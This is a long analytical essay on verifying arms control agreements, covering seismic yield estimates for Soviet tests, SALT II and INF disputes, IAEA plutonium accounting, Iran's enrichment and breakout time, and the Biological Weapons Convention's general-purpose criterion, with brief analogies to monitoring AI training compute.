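An underground explosion sends out several kinds of seismic wave. The P wave, which travels through the body of the Earth much as sound travels through air, arrives first and is the easiest to detect at a distance. Seismologists measure its amplitude, *A*, and the length of one cycle, *T*, and calculate

magnitude = log(*A*/*T*) + *C*,

where *C* corrects for distance. They average the result over many stations. They then find the yield, *q*, from a second formula, whose constants *a* and *b* come from past explosions of known size:

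magnitude = *a* + *b* log *q* + bias correction.

Because the scale is logarithmic, small errors in magnitude become large errors in kilotons. The US government kept its values for *a* and *b* secret, but if *b* were 0.75, an error of 0.2 in magnitude would change the estimated yield by a factor of about 1.8.

The bias correction caused most of the trouble. The Americans had derived their formula from their own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy, while the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits the wave strongly. The same bomb produced a larger signal in Kazakhstan than in Nevada, so the American formula would overestimate the yield of Soviet tests there unless it was corrected.

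American scientists had known about the problem since the mid-1960s. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion called Longshot on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

Calibration would have removed most of the bias. The treaty required each side to hand over geological data and the yields of two past tests for each distinct testing area, but only after ratification. American senators held up ratification partly because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough. This delayed the release of data that might have eased their doubts. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, however, many experts questioned the value of Soviet figures that nobody could check independently.

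### What a reading of 300 kilotons meant

In the 1970s, US officials described their seismic estimates as accurate to within a "factor of two". Under the convention that later became standard, this means that 95 percent of readings fall between half and double the true yield. For a lawful test of exactly 150 kilotons, 95 percent of readings would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, with the rest split evenly above and below that range. Such a test would therefore have a 2.5 percent chance of reading above 300 kilotons, twice the limit.

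A country that tests up to the limit does so many times, which makes a false alarm more likely. If each lawful test has a 97.5 percent chance of measuring below 300, the chance that all of 20 tests do is 0.975^20, or about 60 percent. There is therefore about a 40 percent chance that at least one lawful test looks like a gross violation.

| Reading of a lawful 150-kiloton test | Chance for one test | Chance of at least one in 20 tests |
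|---|---|---|
| Above 150 | 50% | More than 99.9% |
| Above 225 | About 12% | 92% |
| Above 300 | 2.5% | 40% |

The Defense Department told Congress that the same uncertainty created an opportunity for cheating. Its witness said that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", have had a yield as high as 300. Van der Vink and Paine object that a 300-kiloton test would be estimated at 150 or less only about once in 40 times, and would be just as likely to be estimated above 600. A cheater's odds get worse with each test, since two 300-kiloton explosions would both be estimated at 150 or less about once in 1,600 attempts, and three about once in 64,000.

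Smaller violations are harder to detect. Suppose the other side complains only about readings above 300 kilotons. A country that tests at 180 kilotons has a 7 percent chance of triggering a complaint each time, compared with 2.5 percent for one that stays at 150. Over 20 tests, the chance of at least one complaint is 79 percent for the first country and 40 percent for the second, so a complaint would be weak evidence of cheating.

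Combining measurements reduces this kind of random error. Van der Vink and Paine's formula gives the combined accuracy of *n* independent estimates, each accurate to a factor of *K*, as a factor of e^(ln *K*/√*n*). Three methods, each accurate to a factor of 2, would together be accurate to a factor of 1.5. If the same formula applied to the average of 20 tests of equal size, the factor would fall to about 1.17, just enough to expose a country that regularly tested 20 percent above the limit. But averaging does not reduce bias, which shifts every reading in the same direction.

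### The charge of "likely" violations

When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force unit that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration complained privately, and Moscow strongly rejected the charge. In 1977 the unit's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the figures needed a downward correction for bias. But to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test, it chose a correction only about half as large as the seismic data suggested.

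If the bias in Kazakhstan had been as large as Longshot's, a factor of 3.75, correcting half of it on the logarithmic scale would have left a factor of 1.9. Estimates for a lawful 150-kiloton test would then have averaged about 290 kilotons. The actual bias in Kazakhstan may well have been smaller, but the example shows how a cautious correction could make lawful tests at the limit regularly look like violations.

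From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, a 1984 paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that even the partial correction was too generous. It said the Carter administration had used the correction to avoid confronting Moscow, and noted that most of the high readings came from a single area, Shagan River. That pattern is consistent with deliberate cheating, but also with an error in the correction for that area, which would make every reading there too high by a similar proportion.

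Most of the scientific evidence supports the second explanation. Evernden and Marsh (1987) concluded in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* that the US government had overestimated Soviet yields because it had not allowed properly for geology. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed it. All the estimates were within the scatter expected if both countries had complied.

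Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment study, so his article with Paine is not independent of it. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that was collecting its own seismic data in Kazakhstan to show that a wider test ban could be verified. But Livermore, which designed nuclear weapons and had little reason to favour a test ban, ran one of the first statistical studies and also found the Soviet record consistent with the limit.

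The administration did not change its view. In 1988 the director of the arms control agency told Congress that the United States aimed to verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and that it called violations likely because it could not yet do so. By that standard, a party that uses its full allowance will be accused of likely violations until the instruments improve.

Van der Vink and Paine think the accusation was useful to opponents of a complete test ban, who could use doubts about the existing limit to delay anything stricter. Their best evidence comes from Frank Gaffney, who was on the other side of the argument. In 1988, just after leaving the Defense Department, he wrote that some officials valued a new measuring technique because it would be useless for monitoring a complete ban, so spending time on it would delay demands for one.

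### The experiment of 1988

To use the technique, called CORRTEX, engineers drilled a hole about ten metres from the bomb and lowered an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and they estimated the yield from how fast the cable shortened. The Reagan administration said CORRTEX was accurate to a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that seismic methods could do about as well once scientists had calibrated the Soviet site. CORRTEX also depended on careful placement, because an error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable could change the estimate for a test near the limit by about 50 kilotons.

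In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, each government let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. At the American explosion in Nevada, CORRTEX gave readings of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, but the State Department insisted that the test had complied. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismographs had put the explosion at 140 kilotons. American officials had dismissed that kind of instrument as unreliable.

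Neither side was necessarily wrong, since a reading of 163 is well within 30 percent of 140. But one of the American government's own tests had now measured above the limit, and the government gave itself the benefit of the doubt that it had refused the Soviets.

The experiment did help the treaty. The two governments agreed to new rules allowing on-site and seismic measurements of tests planned above 50 kilotons. In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped the word "likely" and said only that past evidence suggested some tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment with making ratification possible. The treaty entered into force on 11 December, seven weeks after the last Soviet nuclear test.

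The Office of Technology Assessment suggests allowing for measurement error, as traffic police do with radar, and estimates that a reading of about 180 or 190 kilotons would be needed to conclude that a violation had probably occurred. Anyone who monitors a cap on training compute will need a similar allowance, and will have to settle how to calibrate the measurements before the first disputed reading.

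### When the argument is about a definition

Better instruments could not settle every dispute. SALT II, the missile treaty of 1979, allowed each side one new type of light intercontinental missile and let it modernise the types it already had. The Soviets declared the SS-24 as their new type, then tested a second missile, the SS-25, which they described as a modernised SS-13 from the 1960s. To qualify, the SS-25 had to stay within 5 percent of the SS-13 in several respects, including throw-weight, the weight a missile can send toward its targets. The Americans said the SS-25 exceeded this limit, and the Soviets disputed the American figure for the SS-13.

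Checking compliance with a 5 percent rule requires accurate figures for both missiles. Suppose the old missile had a throw-weight of 600 kilograms, so its replacement could legally have 630. If the other side had underestimated the old missile by 10 percent, at 540 kilograms, a legal replacement would seem to exceed it by 17 percent. The Soviets made the comparison harder by encrypting radio data from their missile tests. SALT II prohibited encryption only when it impeded verification, so the two governments also argued about whether it did.

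In 1986, President Reagan cited Soviet violations when he announced that the United States would no longer observe SALT II, and the country exceeded one of the treaty's limits that November. This is the clearest Cold War case of a party abandoning a limit when it suspected the other of cheating. But the SS-25 gave Reagan a reason to abandon a treaty he had opposed since before he took office. The Senate had never approved the treaty, and it would already have expired even if it had been ratified.

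The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar was about its purpose, because the ABM Treaty's rule on location did not apply to radars that tracked objects in space. US satellites found the unfinished building in 1983, and nobody could dispute where it stood or which way it faced. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking satellites. It let members of the US Congress visit the site in 1987, admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to take the radar down. The United States could wait because it had found the radar years before the radar could operate.

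The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and both sides destroyed the ones they had. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a new ground-launched cruise missile within the banned range, and it later identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia replied that the missile could fly only 480 kilometres.

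The charge was hard to prove in public because the treaty let a party test a sea- or air-launched missile over longer distances from a fixed launcher on land. According to US intelligence, Russia first flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then flew the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile one. Each flight alone might have looked lawful. But if the American account is right, the tests together gave Russia a mobile missile with a prohibited range, which violated the treaty rather than just circumventing it. Russia made accusations of its own, notably that American missile defence launchers in Romania could also fire cruise missiles.

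The United States suspended its obligations under the INF Treaty in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August. American officials also cited China as a reason for leaving, since it had never joined and most of its land-based missiles had ranges that the treaty denied to the United States. The London naval treaty's escalator clause had let a party respond to an outsider's shipbuilding without leaving. The INF Treaty had no such clause, although it did allow the United States to put similar missiles on ships and aircraft. Because a third competitor can change the value of a two-party limit to its members, China's arsenal would have been a reason to reconsider the treaty even if Russia had complied. The case therefore cannot show that the 9M729 alone ended the treaty.

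### What the commissions could settle

The ABM Treaty created a Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials privately discussed compliance. During the 1970s it dealt with several ambiguous cases. The Americans asked about new silos that looked like missile launchers, and the Soviets said they were protected command posts, which later intelligence supported. When the Americans complained that the Soviets might be testing an air defence radar against ballistic missiles, the activity stopped. The Soviets objected to large shelters over American missile silos, which hid the work inside from satellites, and the Americans eventually changed them.

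Both sides could end these disputes without giving up much, by explaining something or stopping a minor activity. The commission had no power to rule on a case, so it could do little when a government kept giving an implausible explanation, as the Soviet Union did over Krasnoyarsk. The INF Treaty's equivalent body met about the 9M729 in 2016 and 2017 and did not resolve that dispute either.

Such talks also depend on the state of relations between the parties. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, observed in a 1985 book that political progress, unlike the solution to a technical problem, can reverse almost overnight. Seismology kept improving during the 1980s, even when Washington was making its strongest accusations.

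### After detection, what?

Iklé, who later recommended the 75-kiloton limit, had worked on enforcement since before the first test ban. In a *Foreign Affairs* article in January 1961, he asked what happens after one side detects a violation. He thought the debate paid too much attention to detecting violations and too little to whether violators would lose anything. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé 1960), a RAND Corporation study, lists four possible consequences for the violator. World opinion may turn against it, and the injured country may react politically, take military measures to restore the position it would have had without the agreement, or go further than that.

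After the INF Treaty ended, the United States chose to restore the balance. Less than three weeks later, it tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty had banned. Restoring the balance removes the violator's advantage, but it may not leave the violator worse off than if there had been no treaty. Moscow faced a greater penalty for its radar at Krasnoyarsk, because the Americans made the radar's removal a condition of a new strategic arms treaty that the Soviets wanted.

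Iklé's question is harder to answer when the violation is small. If the Soviets had tested at 180 kilotons, the Americans could have restored the balance by testing at 180 themselves, but they would have gained little and might have lost the treaty. The National Institute for Public Policy (2018), in a set of case studies of arms control violations, asks whether each violator expected no response or a penalty it would accept for the gain. Either expectation is reasonable when the violation is too small to justify a strong reaction.

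American officials answered with a standard based on military significance. Paul Nitze, an adviser to Reagan, told the Senate in 1988 that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit of the violation. This is close to the Carter administration's test of whether verification was adequate.

A party can change its judgement of which violations are significant while the treaty stays the same. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted a factor-of-two uncertainty in yield estimates because they believed they would notice a sustained programme of tests over the limit, and that a single undetected one would gain the Soviets little. By 1987 the Defense Department was arguing that even an occasional test at 300 to 450 kilotons mattered, because most Soviet intercontinental missiles carried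 warheads of around 500 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that officials had meanwhile tightened the accuracy they demanded to a factor of 1.3, the same figure they claimed for CORRTEX.

Nitze's standard does not cover small violations that add up. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) had already raised this danger. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added a requirement that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk. In the test ban case, that would have meant looking at the average of many readings, with the bias properly corrected, instead of the one or two highest.

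Applying the standard to frontier AI would mean deciding how much extra training compute changes the balance between rivals, and revising the answer as algorithms improve. The War on the Rocks article describes a hypothetical US–China agreement to declare and monitor large training runs, in which the parties decide beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be. It also warns that the monitoring might expose valuable secrets, much as Moscow feared inspectors would in 1963.

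### The limits that remain

Few of these agreements survive. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and the INF Treaty ended in 2019. New START, which had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, expired in February 2026 with no successor, leaving the United States and Russia without a treaty limit on the size of their nuclear arsenals.

The limits on testing have outlasted every US–Soviet and US–Russian cap on missiles. The 1963 treaty has no end date. The Threshold Test Ban renews every five years unless one party gives notice, and its 150-kiloton limit is still in force even though the United States spent most of the 1980s accusing the Soviet Union of breaking it. A complete ban opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force. The United States signed it but did not ratify it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

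## Iran and the Non-Proliferation Treaty: staying close to a weapon without building one

The test bans and missile treaties limited states that already had nuclear weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, is mainly meant to stop other states from getting them, and almost every state has joined. It permits some uses of nuclear materials and forbids other uses of the same materials, and Iran has stayed close to the line between them for more than twenty years.

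### What the treaty forbids and permits

The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards, the accounts and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, Article IV protects an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*).

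The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power reactors or for bombs. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium gas. Power reactors typically need about 4 percent and bombs about 90. The treaty sets no limit on how far a state may enrich uranium or how much it may keep. William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, told the Senate in 1968 that neither enrichment nor a stockpile for a peaceful programme would break the treaty, provided both were under safeguards.

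A state can therefore learn a lot lawfully. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq separated about 2 grams of plutonium from declared reactor fuel. If this was a civil experiment, it was legal and too small to require a report. Iraq separated another 3 grams from uranium it had secretly irradiated in the same reactor, which was a violation. The chemists would have learned much the same from either batch.

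A state can also build everything it needs under inspection and then leave the treaty, which requires only three months' notice. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list this among the routes to a bomb. According to the slides, the IAEA originally designed its safeguards to catch a different route, the diversion of material from declared plants. North Korea roughly followed the exit route, though it had never accepted full safeguards. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

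A state has nuclear latency, a form of latent capability, when it has the material, plants and skills to build a weapon fairly soon but has not built one. The NPT allows latency as long as inspectors can account for the material.

### How inspectors account for plutonium

Inspectors first need to know how much missing material would matter. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium enriched to at least 20 percent).

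Inspectors then check the plant's books. Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000 and ships out 7,900. It should have 1,100 left. If the operator finds only 1,060, the missing 40 kilograms are "material unaccounted for". This figure should be zero in a store of sealed containers. But a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel to extract plutonium, handles liquids and powders that stick to equipment or end up in waste, so its books almost never balance exactly, even if nobody has taken anything.

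The IAEA expects a standard error of about 1 percent for this kind of plant. A plant handling 8 tonnes of plutonium a year would therefore have an uncertainty of about 80 kilograms, ten times the significant quantity.

Inspectors also have to decide how large a shortfall should raise an alarm. If they want a false alarm in only 5 percent of years, they must set the threshold 1.645 standard errors above zero, at 132 kilograms. They can then be 95 percent sure of detecting a real loss only if it is at least another 1.645 standard errors above the threshold, or about 263 kilograms, which is 33 significant quantities.

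| Plutonium removed in a year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16.5 | 50% |
| 263 kg | 33 | 95% |

The accounts are therefore hardly more likely to trigger an alarm when one bomb's worth of material is missing than when none is. Inspectors could lower the alarm threshold until they had a 95 percent chance of detecting an 8-kilogram loss, but a plant that had lost nothing would then set off the alarm in 94 percent of years.

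A published estimate is close to this figure. In 1990 Marvin Miller, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated the detectable loss for Japan's planned Rokkasho plant, which was to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) reports his result as 246 kilograms. Miller used the same formula, 3.29 times the relative error times the plutonium handled, so his result corresponds to about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium a year instead of 8.

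Balancing the material accounts more often would help inspectors detect sudden losses. The example plant handles about 154 kilograms a week, so with the same 1 percent error, inspectors could detect a sudden loss of about 5 kilograms. But emptying the equipment and measuring everything takes about a week. And if each weekly balance had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, a plant with no theft would have a 93 percent chance of at least one false alarm a year. A thief could still take 154 grams a week and have 8 kilograms by the end of the year. If the instruments were biased in the same direction every week, adding up the weekly accounts would not expose the theft, just as averaging did not remove the bias in seismic readings of Soviet tests.

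Lyman describes several real shortfalls. By 1994, a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan had about 69 kilograms of plutonium unaccounted for, most of which seemed to be stuck inside its equipment. The operator spent $100 million cleaning and replacing the equipment, and announced in late 1996 that less than 10 kilograms remained unaccounted for. At Britain's Thorp plant, a broken pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium for eight months before anyone noticed. The plant's accountants detected the loss before its safety instruments registered it.

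None of these cases turned out to be a diversion. They mainly show that an honest operator can take a long time to explain a shortfall, which gives a dishonest one a chance to stall.

### What seals and cameras add

The IAEA also uses containment and surveillance, chiefly seals and cameras. Inspectors can check a tank's seal to see whether anyone has opened it, so they don't have to infer a theft from a small difference between two large measurements. Suppose seals and cameras had an 80 percent chance of catching the removal of 8 kilograms, independently of the accounts. Combined with the accounts' 6 percent chance, the overall chance of detection would be 81 percent.

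Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, point out that many parts of a reprocessing plant have too many pipes, valves and pumps to monitor with seals and cameras. They regard these tools as a useful addition to better accounting but not a replacement for it. They also warn that operators who hear too many false alarms may start to ignore them, or even switch the detectors off.

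Inspectors can't detect a secret plant by checking seals on declared tanks elsewhere. In 1997 the IAEA therefore introduced the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared material and activities. Commercial secrecy can limit inspections even at declared sites. In 2004 Brazil hid parts of its Resende enrichment plant behind walls and coverings to protect its technology, and inspectors had to negotiate a visit.

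The IAEA expects an accounting error of only 0.2 percent at an enrichment plant, and in normal operation the plant holds no bomb-ready material. The greater worry, which was the main problem in Iran, is how quickly the owner could turn a lawful stock into weapons-grade uranium.

### Fixing breakout time at about a year

In 2002 an opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006, and UN sanctions followed. By 2013 Iran had installed roughly 19,000 centrifuges, and American officials thought it could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two or three months. This period, called the breakout time, does not include making the rest of the weapon.

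In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the five nuclear-weapon states and Germany, which offered sanctions relief. Iran could keep enriching uranium, but the American negotiators wanted a breakout time of at least a year for the first ten years.

| What the deal limited | Permitted level | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium gas, containing about 203 kg of uranium | 15 years |
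| Enriching centrifuges | 5,060 of the oldest type, at Natanz | 10 years |
| The underground plant at Fordow | No uranium enrichment | 15 years |

A rough calculation shows that the limits only work together. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Making one significant quantity of uranium at 90 percent enrichment from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units if the waste still contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. If each of the 5,060 old centrifuges supplied 0.9 units a year, together they would have supplied about 4,550. Starting with the permitted stock of low-enriched uranium would have saved Iran about 950 units, and the remaining 4,450 would have taken a little under 12 months.

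If Iran had held just over four times as much low-enriched uranium, the same centrifuges could have produced enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon in less than four months. Enrichment is mostly a matter of removing the unwanted isotope, uranium-238, and most of it is removed early in the process.

| Enrichment | Atoms of uranium-238 per atom of uranium-235 | Share of the work already done |
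|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 140 | 0 |
| 3.67% | 26 | 73% |
| 20% | 4 | 92% |
| 60% | 0.7 | 98% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 100% |

A cap on enrichment level alone would therefore have let Iran lawfully do nearly three quarters of the work needed for any number of bombs. An AI agreement that paused large training runs but let each party keep accumulating chips would have a similar weakness.

The deal also gave inspectors continuous monitoring at Natanz, and Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol. The penalty for a serious breach was known as "snapback". If another party complained of significant non-performance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could restore the sanctions by vetoing that vote, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran.

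### A tonne too much heavy water

Iran's stock of heavy water slightly exceeded the deal's figure twice in the first year. Heavy water lets a reactor run on natural uranium, and such a reactor can produce plutonium for weapons. Iran had agreed to make any heavy water beyond its needs available for export, and the deal put those needs at an estimated 130 tonnes. Inspectors measured 130.9 tonnes in February 2016, a month after the deal took effect, and 130.1 tonnes in November.

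Iran exceeded the limit by 0.7 percent the first time and by less than 0.1 percent the second. It argued that the figure was an estimate and not a strict cap, so this was arguably marginal compliance. The danger was small in any case, because Iran had already removed the core of its heavy-water reactor at Arak and filled it with concrete.

Iran shipped out 20 tonnes of heavy water soon after the first overrun and 11 tonnes after the second. The United States had agreed to buy 32 tonnes that spring, which helped Iran stay near the limit. Nobody invoked snapback, which would have been far too large a penalty for a tonne of excess, and the parties had no smaller formal penalty. They relied on inspectors to notice the excess and on Iran to correct it, which worked while Iran still wanted the deal.

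### How the limits came off

The United States left the deal in May 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments. President Trump objected mainly to the deal's terms, because its limits would expire and did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. He restored American sanctions, which also deterred European companies from doing business with Iran.

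Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year. It then exceeded them in steps, most of which it announced in advance. In July 2019 it passed the 300-kilogram stock limit and began enriching to about 4.5 percent. It resumed enrichment at Fordow that November, and in January 2020 it said it would no longer observe any limit on centrifuges. A year later it was enriching to 20 percent. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and began enriching to 60 percent in April, after sabotage at Natanz.

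Iranian officials pointed to clauses that let Iran stop meeting its commitments if others failed to meet theirs. They presented each step away from the deal as reversible and as pressure on the Europeans to deliver the promised trade. The Europeans disputed this reading but didn't trigger the snapback of UN sanctions until 2025. Enriching to 60 percent clearly breached the deal's 3.67 percent limit, but it did not by itself breach the NPT, which sets no limit on enrichment.

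In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran's breakout time had fallen from about 12 months in 2018 to about 12 days. That is shorter than the month within which the IAEA generally aims to detect a sudden diversion of bomb-usable material. Only frequent visits or live monitoring could still detect a diversion early enough for a useful response, and Iran had removed many of the IAEA's cameras the year before.

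### The strikes of June 2025 and the loss of inspection

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board of governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the finding concerned Iran's failure, after years of investigation, to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in.

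The IAEA estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. If all of it were at 60 percent, it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. If Iran had still been able to run 5,060 old centrifuges, it could have finished enriching enough for a first bomb in about nine days, on the same assumptions as before. Turning that uranium into metal parts would take another one to three weeks by the IAEA's planning figures, but these assume the state has already built and tested everything else.

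The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known enrichment plants and ended most inspections. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts that Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in late June 2025, citing safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback that August, and the UN sanctions returned in late September. Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid.

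A second war began on 28 February 2026, and attacks hit nuclear facilities again. On 9 September, 15 months after the non-compliance finding, the IAEA board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. According to ABP Live's opinion piece *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), the board had put off the referral three times.

Iran's foreign ministry says that any non-compliance stems from the attacks. The attacks cannot explain the original finding, which came before them, but they did create the present dispute over access to the bombed sites. The referral is unlikely to lead to new penalties. Under snapback, Russia and China could not veto the return of earlier sanctions, but either can veto a new measure, and both voted against the referral. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility", as quoted in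 Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that at a Security Council meeting in October, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, asked Iran for immediate access. In its next report, the agency still could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. According to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility. Iran replied that it could not discuss monitoring while the United States was threatening further attacks.

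Iran remains a member of the NPT. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent, or nearly five significant quantities, remain at one site. It doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025, or whether the plant contains any nuclear material, according to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*.

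### Did the limits buy time?

The deal gave the other parties about a year of warning while Iran kept to it, from January 2016 to July 2019. To make this possible, Iran shipped out about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium and took roughly two thirds of its centrifuges out of service. It would have been very unlikely to do this without an agreement, so the deal was deep in the sense Downs and his colleagues proposed.

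It is less certain that the deal delayed a bomb. American intelligence agencies believed that Iran had stopped designing weapons in 2003, and in March 2025 they still judged that it was not building one. If they were right, the deal lengthened the time Iran would have needed to build a bomb that its leaders had not decided to build. But rivals had to plan in case those leaders changed their minds, and a year would have given the rivals time to negotiate, restore sanctions or prepare an attack.

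Critics of the deal objected that it left Iran with its scientists, its plants and a right to expand once the limits expired. Iran's quick recovery partly supports them, since it raised its uranium enrichment from 3.67 to 60 percent in less than two years. But it did so only after the United States had withdrawn, so the speed also suggests how much the limits had been holding back. The small heavy-water overruns played little part in the deal's collapse. The United States, like Japan with the naval treaties, had new aims and gave up an agreement that the others wanted to keep.

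### Does a threshold position invite attack or imitation?

Israel and the United States did not bomb Iran while the deal's limits held, but they did when Iran was days or weeks from having enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. The timing fits the view that being close to a weapon invites attack, because a rival that expects almost no warning before a bomb is built has a reason to strike early.

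In 1981 Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it had started operating, when Iraq was still years from a bomb. Japan has several tonnes of separated plutonium on its own territory, enough for hundreds of weapons by the IAEA's measure, but nobody has attacked it. Japan accepts full inspection and has no enemy that fears it as Israel fears Iran. A latent weapons capability seems to endanger a country when rivals already suspect its aims and inspectors cannot reassure them.

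The evidence of imitation is weaker. In 2018 the Saudi crown prince said his country would quickly follow if Iran developed a bomb, but he was referring to a finished weapon. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment in a 2009 agreement with the United States, though the agreement lets it ask for new terms if another country in the region gets better ones. None of Iran's Arab neighbours was known to have an enrichment plant when the bombing began in 2025.

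The strikes may also encourage other governments to build a bomb quickly and in secret. Iran's enemies attacked it twice even though it had stopped short of a bomb, while North Korea, which built one, has not suffered a similar attack. But North Korea had protection that most other states would lack, because it could already threaten Seoul with conventional artillery before its first nuclear test.

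## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban whose line depends on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans biological weapons for every member, whereas the NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons and lets the others hold uranium under inspection. The BWC has no inspectors. It opened for signature in April 1972, came into force in March 1975 and has 189 members, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*. Because the negotiators had to leave room for medicine and defence, members can still disagree about where lawful work ends, even though a limit of zero should leave no allowance to use up.

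### What the general-purpose criterion forbids

Article I forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or keep germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes. This rule is called the general-purpose criterion. The treaty could not simply ban anthrax, because laboratories that test anthrax vaccines need the live bacterium. It has no list of forbidden species and no limit in grams. Whether a gram of anthrax is lawful depends on whether it was grown to test a vaccine or to fill a weapon. A large quantity matters mainly because it is hard to justify for a peaceful purpose.

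The rule's big advantage over a limit on tonnage or explosive yield is that it targets the danger itself instead of a proxy, so a state cannot get around it by inventing a new germ. In August 2026 the chair of talks on strengthening the convention mentioned reports that AI had been used to design viruses not previously seen in nature. The 1972 wording already covers such viruses. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a historical comparison by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, suggests that early rules for new technologies work better when they focus on what a weapon is intended to do, because technical details change.

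The drawback is that inspectors cannot measure purpose as they can a quantity of anthrax. To defend against a germ, scientists study how it infects people, survives in the air and resists drugs. Enemark points out in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* that a weapons developer would have to master the same subjects. Article I also doesn't mention research. A defence programme can therefore give a state a latent ability to make weapons, and a state that wants more can describe a good deal of weapons work as defence.

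American officials have drawn the convention's line in different places. In 1989 the commander of the army's main biodefence laboratory told the Senate that the convention prohibited research to make germs more virulent, more stable or easier to spread. In 2004 the deputy director of a new US biodefence centre summarised its tasks as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse". A year later the State Department accused China of keeping parts of an offensive programme, and pointed to Chinese papers on how bacteria survive in aerosols. Enemark sees a double standard in how the United States judges its own research and China's.

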